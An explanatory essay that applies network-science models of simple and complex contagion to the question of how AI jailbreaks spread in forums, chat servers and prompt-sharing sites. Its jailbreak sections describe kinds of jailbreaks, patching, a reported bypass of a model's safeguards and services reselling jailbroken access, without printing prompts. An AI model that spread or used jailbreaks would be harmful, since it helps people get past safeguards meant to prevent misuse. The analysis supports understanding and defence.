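# Complex contagion and the spread of AI jailbreaks in online communities

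## What are contagions, clustered networks and jailbreaks?

A social contagion is anything that people pick up from one another, such as news, a fashion, a habit or a technique. For decades, sociologists have studied how contagions spread, first in villages, workplaces and circles of friends, and later on social media. A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model give answers that its safeguards are meant to prevent. People have shared jailbreaks online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

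A jailbreak posted in a forum might spread like news, which a person can pick up from one contact and pass on to the next, or like joining a protest, which most people do only after they see several others doing it. News and protests spread best through differently shaped networks, so anyone who wants to predict or slow the spread of jailbreaks needs to know which one a jailbreak resembles.

### Ties, clusters and shortcuts

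A network is a set of people and the ties between them. A tie can be a friendship, a working relationship, or just one account reading another's posts. For example, a network of eight people might contain two groups of four. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev all know one another, and so do Erik, Fay, Gus and Hana. The only tie between the groups is the one between Dev and Erik.

A person's degree is the number of contacts they have, so Ana has degree 3 and Dev has degree 4. A person's clustering is the fraction of pairs among their contacts who know each other. Ana's three contacts make three possible pairs, and all three pairs know each other, so her clustering is 1. Dev's four contacts make six possible pairs, but Erik knows none of the other three, so three of the six pairs know each other and Dev's clustering is 0.5. The tie between Dev and Erik is a long tie, because they share no contacts and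 their tie joins distant parts of the network. Nothing that starts with Ana could reach Hana without it.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter made long ties famous with *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). He took the strength of a tie to be some mixture of time spent together, emotional intensity, mutual confiding and favours exchanged, and argued that the stronger the tie between two people, the more their circles overlap. If Dev were close to both Ana and Erik, they would probably have met, because Dev would spend a lot of time with each of them and because close friends tend to be alike. Ana and Erik would then have a tie, and Dev would no longer be the only link between their groups. So the ties that bridge separate groups are nearly always weak.

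If everyone tells a rumour only to close friends, many people hear it more than once, because close friends share friends, and the rumour may die out inside a few cliques. It keeps reaching new people if they tell it to acquaintances instead.

Granovetter's best-known evidence came from professionals and managers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Among 54 who had found the job through a contact, 16.7% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, 55.6% less often than that but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. These figures are weaker support than their fame suggests, because most of anyone's ties are weak, and most job tips might come through weak ties simply because there are more of them. Granovetter conceded in a footnote that he had no baseline to rule this out. A school study that he cited avoids this problem. Its researchers asked 851 pupils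 to rank their eight best friends, then started from small random groups and followed the choices outward. They reached the fewest people by following first and second choices, and the most by following seventh and eighth choices. Each pupil contributed two choices in both cases, so the number of ties alone cannot explain the difference. But the study traced only the paths along which something could spread, not the spread of anything real.

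Granovetter made the claim about "whatever is to be diffused". He noted that people resist a risky or deviant activity more than a safe one, and that more of them would have to take it up early on before it could set off a chain reaction. He still thought that people with many weak ties were best placed to spread it. Whether he was right matters a lot for jailbreaks, which are at least mildly deviant.

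A network needs very few long ties to make the distances between people short, as Watts and Strogatz showed in *Collective dynamics of ‘small-world’ networks* in 1998. They started with a ring in which each person has ties only to the nearest neighbours, then moved the ends of some ties to random places on the ring. With 1,000 people and ten contacts each, by their formulas, the typical distance between two people is about 50 steps in the original ring and about 3 steps once every tie is random. Making every tie random also destroys the clustering, but there is a wide range between these extremes where distances have already fallen sharply and clustering has hardly changed. This is because a single shortcut brings two people closer together, along with their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours, whereas losing one local tie reduces clustering in only one neighbourhood.

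Real networks can combine short paths with high clustering. Watts and Strogatz studied about 225,000 film actors, counting two as tied if they had appeared in a film together. The average distance between actors was 3.65 steps, against 2.99 in a random network of the same size, but the clustering coefficient was 0.79, against 0.00027. They also simulated a disease that a single infected neighbour could pass on, and found that a few shortcuts in their rewired rings let it spread much more easily.

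### One contact or several

In a simple contagion, every exposure has the same chance of causing adoption. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) gives the example of a football score. Once one person has told you who won, you can tell the next person without checking with anyone else.

In a simple contagion, a single exposure doesn't always lead to adoption. If each exposure has an independent chance P of causing adoption, the chance of having adopted after E exposures is 1 − (1 − P)^E. When P is 10%, that is 10% after one exposure, 19% after two and about 27% after three. Adoption therefore rises with exposure even in a simple contagion, so a rising curve alone doesn't show that a contagion is complex.

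In a complex contagion, exposure to several different adopters raises the chance of adoption by more than independent exposures would. Suppose one friend's example has a 10% chance of persuading you. If the exposures were independent, two friends would raise that to 19%, but in a complex contagion they might raise it to 40%. The extra 21 points are social reinforcement. It has to come from different people, so a friend who asks five times counts as only one source. Joining a protest is a common example, since someone who would feel foolish or unsafe going with one acquaintance may be happy to go with four. Centola and Macy used a stricter definition, in which a person must have contact with at least two adopters before adopting. Later models let a single contact sometimes succeed, and the looser definition given here covers both.

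In the network of eight people, Ana hears the score and tells Dev, Dev tells Erik, and Erik tells Hana, so the news crosses the network in three steps. Now suppose that Ana and Ben decide to join a protest, and that everyone else will go only if two of their contacts are going. Carla and Dev each know both Ana and Ben, so they join. Dev is the only person Erik knows who is going, so Erik stays at home, and so do Fay, Gus and Hana. The long tie that carried the score fails to spread the protest, and Centola and Macy built their model on that failure.

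Online acts that are equally easy can still show the same split. In *Complex contagions*, a later handbook chapter, Centola describes a study by two Facebook researchers, Bogdan State and Lada Adamic. Popular photos spread on the site after a single contact, on average. In March 2013, nearly three million users changed their profile picture to an equals sign in support of same-sex marriage, but most did so only after several friends had. State and Adamic attribute the difference to risk, because some of a user's friends were likely to disapprove of the new picture. If they are right, the technical ease of copying a jailbreak does not determine which kind of contagion it is.

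### Jailbreaks, safeguards and patches

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train them to refuse certain requests. Most add further safeguards, such as classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the request or the answer and block whatever looks dangerous. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a typical jailbreak wraps a forbidden request in additional text that tricks the model into answering.

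Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, distinguishes minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks. Minor ones only unlock requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block out of caution. Narrow harmful ones unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. Universal ones can be reused with many different requests. For a more precise test of universality, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set eight target questions and asked whether any single attack could get answers to all of them as detailed as an unprotected model would give. No attack did in more than 1,700 hours of trying. Universality matters for spread because strangers can use a universal jailbreak for their own requests, whereas a narrow one is useful only to people who want the same thing.

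A patch is a change to a model or its filters that stops a known jailbreak from working. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms on ordinary coding work. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, so people should keep finding new jailbreaks and developers should keep patching them. Unlike a football score, which stays true however long it takes to reach you, a jailbreak may stop working before a second friend mentions it. A short life therefore does the most to limit a contagion that depends on people hearing from second and third friends.

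People do not always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have broken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The company's verdict may affect the spread of a prompt less than one would expect, at least at first, because people pass on what they believe works.

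People share jailbreaks on several kinds of platform. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected prompts posted during ChatGPT's first year or so, and its sources are still a fair guide to these platforms, although some are no longer available. Forums such as Reddit sort posts into topic boards that anyone can read. One board, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, was devoted to jailbreaks until Reddit banned it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Chat servers, mostly on Discord, admit people by invitation link, and members talk in channels that outsiders cannot see. Anonymous imageboards let people post without a name or lasting account, and Shen and colleagues collected nothing from them. On prompt-sharing sites such as FlowGPT, users upload and tag prompts, and on one of these sites, JailbreakChat, they also voted on how well each jailbreak worked. Code repositories, where programmers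 publish files for others to copy, hold collections of prompts, most of them harmless. On social media, people can share a jailbreak with all their followers, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns that bad actors could exploit a powerful one posted this way before the developer patches it.

### Prompt, skill and misuse

Three things can spread through online communities: a ready-made jailbreak prompt, the skill of writing one, and the decision to use AI for harm. They may not all spread in the same way.

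A ready-made jailbreak prompt is the closest to a football score in how it spreads. Readers can copy it in seconds and test it themselves, without asking what friends think.

The skill of writing jailbreaks takes longer to pick up. It includes knowing what tends to work and how to reword a prompt that has stopped working. Prompts and skill often spread together. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, relays a WIRED report about a since-deleted Reddit thread where users traded both prompts and techniques for turning photos of clothed women into revealing images. The two are still worth distinguishing, as professional assessors of jailbreaks do. CNAS distinguishes published techniques from published prompts. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity has separate scores for how easily an attacker can get hold of a technique and how much effort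 and expertise it then takes to turn it into a working attack. A patch should set back people who have only the prompt far more than people who have the skill, who can write another.

The decision to use AI for harm need not depend on either. Plenty of people try jailbreaks with no harmful purpose. According to PiunikaWeb, people in 2022 mostly wanted to get ChatGPT to tell a joke it shouldn't. Many of those who do mean harm seem to have meant it before they had AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the groups the company banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing ways of working. One of them appeared to be an organised scam network in Cambodia. These are only the cases OpenAI caught, and they lean towards organised groups. A teenager who drifts into making deepfakes because everyone in a thread is doing it would be much closer to the protest.

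Someone who has decided to misuse AI can now also buy a service that allows it. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes a subscription chatbot that resells jailbroken access to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and markets it directly to criminals. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes another subscription service, sold on a hacking forum, that can generate malware. Customers of either service need no jailbreak prompt and no skill. Misuse could therefore spread through a circle of acquaintances without anyone sharing a jailbreak, and a researcher who counted reposted prompts would not detect it.

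## Why did Centola find that clustering helps some behaviours spread?

In 2007 the sociologists Centola and Macy used a simple model to show that a behaviour which needs two adopting contacts can stall on a network where news would reach everyone. Three years later Centola placed more than 1,500 people in networks he had designed, and a new behaviour spread further and faster where people's contacts were also each other's contacts. The experiment was not a straightforward test of the model, because some participants must have adopted after hearing from only one contact, which cannot happen in the basic model.

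### A ring of sixteen people

Centola and Macy began with the same ring as Watts and Strogatz and changed only how many of a person's contacts must adopt before that person does. They raised this threshold from one to two or more, and a person in their model always adopts on reaching it and never before. They also gave everyone the same threshold, number of contacts and influence, so that any difference in spread had to come from the pattern of ties.

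A ring of sixteen people, numbered in order, is small enough to work through by hand. Each person has degree 4, with ties to the two nearest people on either side, so person 3 has ties to 1, 2, 4 and 5. The threshold is two, meaning that a person adopts the behaviour once two of their contacts have.

One adopter can't persuade anyone here, so the contagion has to start with at least two. (In their simulations, Centola and Macy started with a randomly chosen person and all of that person's contacts.) Suppose that 1 and 2 have adopted. At the first step, 3 has two adopting contacts and adopts, while 4 has only one and waits. At the second step, 4 adopts because 2 and 3 both have. Person 5 follows at the third step. Adoption spreads the same way in the other direction, to 16, then 15, then 14. It advances by one person per step on each side and reaches everyone in seven steps. If one contact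 were enough, it would advance by two people per step on each side and take four steps.

We can now replace the tie between 2 and 4 with a tie between 2 and 10, on the far side of the ring. If people need only one adopting contact, 10 adopts at the first step and passes the contagion on from there, so the whole ring adopts in three steps. If they need two, the long tie doesn't help at first, because 10 has only one adopting contact.

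The missing tie slows the spread. Person 3 still adopts, but 4 and 5 now have only 3 as an adopting contact, so the spread stops on that side. Everyone from 4 onwards has to wait for adoption to reach them from the other side, and the ring takes eleven steps instead of seven. The long tie saves one step, since 10 can adopt as soon as 12 has, without waiting for 11.

Moving a tie on the other side as well stops the contagion after only 3 and 16 have joined the original pair. If 1 loses the tie to 15 and gains one to 9, then 14 and 15 have only 16 as an adopting contact, and 9 and 10 also have just one each.

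| Ties on the ring of sixteen | Steps if one contact is enough | Steps if people need two |
|---|---|---|
| All local | 4 | 7 |
| One local tie replaced by a long tie | 3 | 11 |
| Two replaced, one on each side of the starting pair | 3 | Never (stops at 4 people) |
| All local, plus three long ties that land together | 3 | 4 |

### Wide bridges

The last row of the table shows a shortcut that works for a complex contagion. The network keeps all its local ties and gains three more, from 1 to 10, from 2 to 10 and from 2 to 11. Person 10 now has two adopting contacts and adopts at the first step. Person 11 adopts at the second, because 2 and 10 have both adopted. People 10 and 11 are then neighbouring adopters, as 1 and 2 were at the start, and adoption spreads outward from them too. If the three ties had led to three people in different parts of the ring, each would have had only one adopting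 contact and would not have adopted.

A wide bridge is a set of overlapping ties that connects several members of one group to members of another. If people adopt a behaviour only after *i* of their contacts have, the bridge needs *i* ties to the first person in the second group. The next person already has the first as a contact and so needs only *i* − 1 ties from the bridge, and so on down to one. The total is *i*(*i* + 1)/2 ties, which is three for a threshold of two, six for a threshold of three and ten for a threshold of four.

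The same arithmetic explains why the spread on the small ring was so easy to stop. On an unaltered ring where everyone has *k* contacts, each stretch has *k*(*k* + 2)/8 ties to the next. With four contacts each, there are three ties, exactly the number a threshold of two requires, so losing any one of them halts the spread. With ten contacts each, there are fifteen ties, twelve more than required, so some could be moved to form shortcuts without halting the spread.

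However, random rewiring rarely builds a wide bridge. Centola and Macy found that even on a ring of sixteen, three randomly moved ties are very unlikely to form one, and the loss of those ties from their original places is almost certain to break the ring.

The distance between two people in a complex contagion also depends on wide bridges. In *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, Guilbeault and Centola (2021) proposed a distance measure for contagions that need several adopting contacts, which counts only steps across wide bridges. In an example from his handbook chapter, Centola draws two people who are directly tied but nine steps apart for a complex contagion.

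### Random ties in a larger network

A ring is unusually fragile because a contagion cannot get around a break in it. Centola and Macy therefore ran simulations on a grid of 40,000 people, each tied to the eight people on the surrounding squares. They rewired a growing share of the ties at random while keeping each person's number of ties the same.

When people needed only one contact who had adopted, the contagion spread faster as more ties were made random. When they needed two, the first few random ties made no difference, a moderate number sped up the spread, and a larger number slowed it down again. The contagion failed once about 10% of ties were random. When people needed three, it failed at about 3%. Every run ended with either at least 99% of people adopting or fewer than 1%.

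In the 2007 model, long ties sometimes help a complex contagion spread. At low thresholds, the contagion spread fastest through a mostly clustered network with some random ties. The range in which random ties helped narrowed as the threshold rose. In a larger simulation where everyone had 48 contacts, it disappeared once people needed more than 16 of their contacts to adopt before they would adopt themselves.

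Centola and Macy also tried a network in which most people had fewer than five contacts and a few had more than a hundred, which is closer to the pattern of followings on social media. With a threshold of two, a contagion almost always failed to spread once more than 0.1% of the ties were random. A well-connected person can supply only one of the two contacts that each follower needs, and people with few contacts have no spare ties to lose.

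All of these networks were artificial. Centola and Macy noted that in one realistic kind, where many small, dense groups have only a few ties between them, extra random ties might instead help a complex contagion spread. Invitation-only chat servers could well have this structure.

### Why one contact might not be enough

The threshold is an assumption in the model. Centola and Macy offered four reasons why real people might have one, and more than one reason can apply to the same behaviour.

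Strategic complementarity means that an act is worth more when others do it too. A worker who strikes alone loses a day's pay and changes nothing, but a strike by the whole shift may win something for everyone. Centola's handbook chapter gives Twitter and Facebook as examples, since a social media site is of little use to someone whose friends aren't on it.

Credibility matters when people are unsure whether something works or is true. Centola and Macy cite a 1966 study by James Coleman and colleagues, in which doctors tended to hold back from new treatments until other doctors they knew had taken them up. A strange story, such as an urban legend, is also more believable from several people than from one, but only if they didn't get it from each other. Two contacts who know each other are less likely to be independent sources than two who don't, so credibility is the reason that fits least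 well with clustering. The model counts any two adopters equally, whether or not they know each other.

Legitimacy is about what other people will think. The first person in a circle of friends to get a new hairstyle or piercing risks ridicule, and the risk falls as more of the friends get one. The equals sign that Facebook users added to their profiles in 2013 is probably another example.

Emotional contagion is the excitement that builds when people gather and react to one another, as in a protest crowd. Someone who would feel little on hearing about a march from one friend may get swept up in it when surrounded by people already marching.

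People who haven't adopted matter more for some of these reasons than for others. A rumour may become credible once someone has heard it from two or three people, however many others have never mentioned it. Where legitimacy or coordination is at stake, Centola argues in the handbook chapter, people usually look at the share of their contacts who have adopted, because each one who hasn't is a sign that the behaviour isn't widely accepted. Two adopters might then persuade someone with four contacts but wouldn't persuade someone with 500. This would make people with many contacts slow to adopt anything controversial.

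Someone who can test a jailbreak alone may not need reinforcement from several contacts. In 2007 it was unclear whether people needed it even for the behaviours Centola and Macy had in mind, and they knew of no study that had directly tested the need for wide bridges. They pointed out that Swedish trade unions and student protests in China had spread from one neighbourhood or dormitory to the next, as their model would predict. But neighbours also see more of each other, which alone could explain the pattern.

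The closest thing to a test was a 2006 study of the blogging site LiveJournal by Lars Backstrom and colleagues. They found that people with friends in a community were more likely to join it if those friends were also friends with one another. But people choose their friends, and a tight group of friends probably has interests in common, so its members might have joined the same community without influencing each other.

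### The 2010 experiment

Centola avoided this problem by deciding who had ties to whom. For *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (*Science*, 2010), he recruited 1,528 people from health websites and placed them in an online health community built for the study. Each person created an anonymous profile with a user name, an avatar and a list of health interests, and was assigned a fixed set of six or eight "health buddies". Participants could not contact their buddies directly or see anyone else in the network. They learned what their buddies were doing only through emails from the study.

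Centola tracked whether participants registered for an online forum where members could find and rate health resources. Nobody outside the experiment had access to the forum or knew about it, so only a participant's buddies could encourage them to join. He started each network with one randomly placed "seed", who invited their buddies to register. Whenever a participant registered, each of their buddies received an email inviting them to register too, so someone with three registered buddies got three emails.

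Centola randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, many of a person's buddies were also each other's buddies, in a regular pattern like that of the grid. He made the random networks by shuffling the ties in this pattern, which removed most of the clustering but left everyone with the same number of buddies. Participants in both kinds of network had the same experience until the invitations began to arrive.

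He ran six trials, each with one clustered network and one random network of the same size. One trial had 98 people per network, three had 128 and two had 144. People had eight buddies each in the two largest trials and six in the others.

After three weeks, an average of 53.77% of people in the clustered networks had registered, against 38.26% in the random ones. To compare speeds, Centola measured how long each network in a pair took to reach the largest share of registrations that both achieved. The clustered networks gained about 24 registrations a day and the random ones fewer than six, a more than fourfold difference. Both results were statistically significant despite the small number of trials. According to *Spreading Behavior Online*, a summary from Centola's own lab, the Network Dynamics Group, registration spread further and faster in the clustered network in every trial. In the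 article itself, Centola wrote more cautiously that adoption "typically" went further in the clustered networks.

As the theory predicts, participants were also significantly more likely to register after a second email than after only one. A third raised the likelihood again, though by less. Further emails had no significant effect, which Centola put down to how few people received that many. A simple contagion could produce some of this rise, but the difference between the networks is harder to explain that way. In a clustered network, more of the invitations go to people who have already registered, so a simple contagion should have spread better in the random networks, but registration spread better in the clustered ones.

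Social reinforcement also seems to have affected what people did after they joined. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email came back to the forum, compared with more than 30% of those who had received two and 40% of those who had received three. This is weaker evidence than the network comparison, because nobody assigned participants to register after a particular number of emails. People with several buddies in the forum may simply have had more reason to go back.

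### How far the result carries

The experiment shows that the pattern of ties alone can change how far and how fast a behaviour spreads, and that clustering can help. Centola ruled out the usual alternative explanations, such as friends having similar tastes or people making new friends along the way, but he did so by creating conditions that are rare outside the experiment.

Registering for a forum takes almost no effort. Centola expected people to need more reinforcement for harder behaviours, such as dieting or getting vaccinated, but he did not test this. The ease of registering is less of a concern when applying his findings to jailbreaks, because copying a ready-made prompt is about as easy as filling in a registration form.

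Participants were also strangers to their buddies. MIT News' *Better health through social networking* describes the finding as one about "people they already know well", which doesn't fit the experiment. Centola thought that friendship would make the effect of clustering stronger, but his results suggest that reinforcement doesn't require it, which makes them more relevant to pseudonymous forums.

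Centola's networks were small, with at most 144 people in each. Lü, Chen and Zhou (2011), in *Small world yields the most effective information spreading*, simulated news that people are more likely to believe each time they hear it. Clustered networks sometimes did better than random ones, as in Centola's experiment, but random networks improved relative to clustered ones as the number of people grew. In one set of simulations with 10,000 people, about 205 came to believe the news on a fully clustered ring, 4,049 on a random network, and 6,593 on a slightly rewired ring. The last result fits the 2007 finding that some random ties can help.

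Each trial began with a single seed, so some participants must have registered after one email. If everyone had needed two registered buddies, nobody would have followed the seed, as Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) point out in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) note in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* that studies of social contagion tend to find a substantial chance of adoption after a single contact. Registration in Centola's experiment therefore fits only the looser definition of a complex contagion, in which a single contact sometimes succeeds.

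Wan and colleagues re-ran the experiment as a simulation, using networks of the same sizes and shapes and trying many combinations of the chance of registering after one email and the chance after two. Clustered networks did better for some combinations and random networks for others. They concluded that Centola's design had favoured clustering, because participants had few buddies and because a single email soon gets buried under other messages. For some combinations, the outcome varied so much from run to run that one pair of networks could easily give a misleading result, and Centola had only six pairs. Lazer had praised the experiment when it came out, and told MIT News that it called for "more research in natural settings".

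An open forum is one such setting, and it lacks most of the experiment's controls. People there choose what to read and whom to follow, so the ties change while a jailbreak is spreading, and people who already want one tend to gather in the same places. Their numbers of contacts vary widely, because most posts reach a handful of readers and a few reach thousands. They can also find a jailbreak through a search engine or a news story without any of their contacts having used it. Someone reading an anonymous board can't tell whether two posts praising the same prompt came from one person or two, whereas every email in the experiment stood for a different buddy.

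## Does clustering still help when one exposure can be enough?

Clustering usually doesn't help when one exposure can be enough. It has an advantage in the 2007 model because someone with only one adopting contact never adopts. If people sometimes adopt after a single exposure, long ties can also spread the behaviour, and in most simulated cases a random network spreads it at least as far as a clustered one. Clustering keeps its advantage mainly when people almost never adopt after contact with one adopter but nearly always do after contact with several.

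### How rare adoptions put long ties to work

In the ring of sixteen people, a small chance of adopting after one exposure is enough to restart a stalled contagion. With two ties moved, the contagion stopped after four people (16, 1, 2 and 3) had adopted. Six others (4, 5, 9, 10, 14 and 15) have exactly one adopting contact each. Suppose each has a 5% chance per step of adopting anyway. The chance that at least one does so in a given step is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, so the average wait is about four steps. Any one of the six can restart the spread. If 9 adopts, for example, then 10 has two adopting contacts, 2 and 9, and the contagion can start spreading on the far side of the ring.

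In a paper first circulated in 2018 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, Eckles and colleagues proved that something similar happens in large networks. They took a ring on which everyone has four contacts, kept each person's ties to the neighbour on either side, and replaced the other ties with random ones. In their basic model, two adopting contacts always persuade a person, and one adopting contact has a small chance *q* of doing so at each step. A contagion needs between *n*/4 and *n*/2 steps to reach all *n* people on the original ring, but roughly √*n*/*q* steps on the rewired ring, ignoring a factor that grows very slowly. If the population quadruples, the contagion takes four times as long on the original ring but only twice as long on the rewired one. In a large enough network, it therefore spreads faster on the rewired ring, provided that *q* is well above 1/√*n*, which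 is one in a thousand for a million people.

The square root comes from the chance that two long ties end at the same person. At first the contagion spreads slowly along the ring from neighbour to neighbour, through rare adoptions after a single contact. Each new adopter also has long ties that end at random places. A person reached by one of these ties rarely adopts, but a person reached by two always does. The chance that two ties reach the same person grows quickly because the number of pairs of adopters rises with the square of the number of adopters, just as two people in a group of only 23 probably share a birthday. In a network of a million, a stretch of about a thousand adopters is enough to make such an overlap likely. The two ties then form what Eckles and colleagues call a "wide-enough" bridge, so long ties help here partly by forming wide bridges by accident.

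If people need three adopting contacts, three long ties have to reach the same person. In a population of a million, that becomes likely only once the stretch has grown to about 10,000 people. The proof then requires *q* to be well above one in a hundred.

The result depends on the rewired ring keeping a tie between every pair of immediate neighbours, so that the contagion can always spread locally. A few long ties can also hinder the spread, as on the ring of sixteen, because they rarely end in the same place. Adoption must also last, because the growing stretch of adopters keeps breaking up if people drop the behaviour easily.

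Centola and Macy tried a softer threshold in 2007 and found that clustering still helped. Eckles and colleagues attributed this to people in that simulation reconsidering at every step, even after they had adopted. Wan and colleagues repeated the test with permanent adoption and found that the result depended on how soft the threshold was. Clustering helped when a single contact had about a 2% chance of success, but hurt when the chance was about 12%. In an earlier simulation by Eckles and colleagues, with 1,000 people and four contacts each, the rewired ring did better than the original once the chance passed 0.74%, so the tipping point evidently varies a lot with the network.

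Eckles and colleagues also simulated contagions on hundreds of real networks, including Facebook friendships at American colleges and ties between households in Chinese, Indian and Ugandan villages. One contact had a 5% chance of success, and two were always enough. In all five sets of networks, moving 10% of the ties to random places reduced the average time to reach 90% of people. Adding random ties also sped up the spread more than adding ties between friends of friends. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more random ties sped it up more than adding 25% more such ties between friends of friends. The effects were in the same direction when one contact had only a 0.1% chance of success.

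That exercise simulated adoption on real networks. Adopters in the main simulations kept influencing their contacts indefinitely, so almost everyone would eventually have adopted on any of the networks. The results therefore concern the speed of spread. But speed largely determines how many people a jailbreak reaches when a patch may soon disable it.

### A model with two chances

Eckles and colleagues mostly assumed that people always adopt once they reach the threshold. Wan and colleagues, in the version of their paper that *PNAS* published in July 2025, let the chance vary both below and above it. Their model has five settings:

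- *k*, the degree, is the number of contacts each person has.
- *i*, the reinforcement threshold, is the number of different adopting contacts at which reinforcement begins.
- *p1* is the chance of adoption per exposure below the threshold.
- *p2* is the chance of adoption per exposure at or above it.
- *T*, the time of influence, is the number of steps for which an adopter goes on influencing contacts.

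The model counts exposures one at a time, even if several arrive together. Suppose that *i* is 2, *p1* is 10% and *p2* is 30%. Someone's first exposure then has a 10% chance of leading to adoption, and their second has a 30% chance. Someone exposed to two adopters has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%, chance of adopting, compared with 19% in a simple contagion where each exposure has a 10% chance. Earlier exposures still count, so two friends who adopted weeks apart count as two. A single friend who stays influential for several steps gets several tries, but if *i* is 2 or more, each try has only the lower chance, *p1*.

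When *p1* equals *p2*, the contagion is simple. When *p1* is 0, *p2* is 1 and adopters stay influential permanently, the model is essentially Centola and Macy's.

Wan and colleagues compared two kinds of network. The clustered one was a ring with only local ties, and they made the random one by shuffling those ties while keeping *k* contacts per person. Networks with four contacts per person had 1,000 people, those with eight had 2,000, and so on. Each run began with *i* adopters, made up of one randomly chosen person and *i* − 1 of that person's contacts. They ran every combination of settings 100 times on each kind of network.

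In a small example, everyone has four contacts, *i* is 2, and two neighbours have already adopted. In the first step, they reach four people on the ring, two of whom hear from both, and six people on the random network, who hear from one each. If *p1* is 10% and *p2* is 50%, the ring gains 1.3 new adopters on average and the random network 0.6. If *p1* is 30% and *p2* is 40%, the random network gains slightly more, 1.8 against 1.76. The random network reaches more people, but a larger share of those reached on the ring adopt. Wan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reach and reinforcement.

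### When a random network is enough

While adopters are still rare on a large random network, two of them hardly ever share a contact. Nearly everyone who hears of the behaviour hears of it from only one person, so *p2* almost never applies. Whether the contagion takes off therefore depends on *p1*, and Wan and colleagues calculated how high *p1* must be for that to happen.

Someone who has just adopted has *k* contacts. One of them passed the behaviour on and has already adopted, which leaves *k* − 1 people to influence. Each of those people is exposed once per step for *T* steps, and so adopts with probability 1 − (1 − *p1*)^*T*. The average number of new adopters per adopter is

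(*k* − 1) × [1 − (1 − *p1*)^*T*].

If this number is below one, each generation of adopters is smaller than the last and the contagion dies out. If it is above one, the contagion can keep growing, as in an epidemic. Setting it equal to one and solving for *p1* gives the critical value:

*p1\** = 1 − (1 − 1/(*k* − 1))^(1/*T*).

With four contacts and one step of influence, *p1\** is 1/3, or about 0.33, because an adopter has three people left to influence and must persuade one of them on average. With eight contacts it falls to 1/7, or about 0.14, and if those contacts are exposed for five steps instead of one, it falls to about 0.03. With 50 contacts and five steps it is about 0.004, so a behaviour could spread widely even if only one in 250 exposures led to adoption.

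Neither *p2* nor *i* appears in the formula, so reinforcement from a second contact, however strong, does almost nothing to start a contagion on a random network. The formula describes averages, so a contagion above the critical value can still die out by chance in its first few steps. Even so, the simulated boundary was close to the calculated one.

On the ring, *p2* matters from the first step. If *p1* is zero and *i* is 2, two neighbouring adopters with eight contacts each share six of those contacts. For those six to produce two new adopters on average, *p2* must be at least 1/3. Wan and colleagues found that spread on the ring requires a higher *p2* than this kind of calculation suggests, because a contagion can still fail after a good start.

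### Four outcomes

The two conditions divide the possible combinations of *p1* and *p2* into four regions. The table's examples use eight contacts, a reinforcement threshold of two and one step of influence.

| Region | Chances of adoption | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p1* low, *p2* high | Spreads further on the clustered network | *p1* = 0.01, *p2* = 1 |
| 2 | *p1* above the critical value, *p2* not much higher | Spreads further on the random network | *p1* = 0.2, *p2* = 0.25 |
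| 3 | Both high | Spreads fully on both, but faster on the random network | *p1* = 1, *p2* = 1 |
| 4 | Both low | Hardly spreads on either | *p1* = 0.05, *p2* = 0.1 |

Region 2 is the hardest to reconcile with the original theory. In the example, a second contact reinforces the first, and people are more likely to adopt than in a simple contagion with the same *p1*. The behaviour still spreads better without clustering, because too many exposures in the ring reach people who have already adopted.

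Contagion reached more people in clustered networks, by at least 5% of the population, in at most 22% of the combinations (the 2024 preprint gave 18%). That maximum came with ten contacts per person, one step of influence and a reinforcement threshold of two.

A higher reinforcement threshold shrinks the advantage of clustering because fewer people on the ring ever hear from enough adopters. Those who do must be almost certain to adopt for the contagion to keep spreading. The higher threshold has little effect on the random network, where spread hardly depends on reinforcement.

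More contacts and a longer time of influence shrink Region 1 by lowering *p1\**. Both help the contagion spread on both networks, but once it can reach everyone through random ties, clustering cannot extend its reach. Adding contacts has this effect only above about ten contacts. With four, six or eight, the two networks differ less in how far they spread a behaviour, so clustering has a clear advantage less often.

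In the extreme case where adopters stay influential permanently, *p1\** falls to zero, so clustered networks reach further only if *p1* is practically zero too. A changed profile picture is closer to this extreme than a "like" on a post, because friends keep seeing the picture for weeks, while newer posts soon push the liked post out of view.

Sassine and Rahmandad (2024), in *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?*, also found that even a low chance of adoption after one contact favours random networks. They found that how long people stay engaged is critical too, and concluded that a short time hinders spread on random networks but not on clustered ones. Wan and colleagues disagree, pointing out that Sassine and Rahmandad fixed *p2* at 1 and that, with a lower *p2*, a short time hinders spread on clustered networks as well.

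For clustering to help, *p2* also has to be at least about twice *p1*. The lowest ratio at which clustered networks outperformed random ones by 5% was 1.90, with 20 contacts, a reinforcement threshold of two and influence lasting one step. Longer influence or a higher threshold raised this minimum. The gap has to be large because *p2* must make up for the ring's wasted exposures, while *p1* must stay low enough for the random network to fail. According to Wan and colleagues, studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two.

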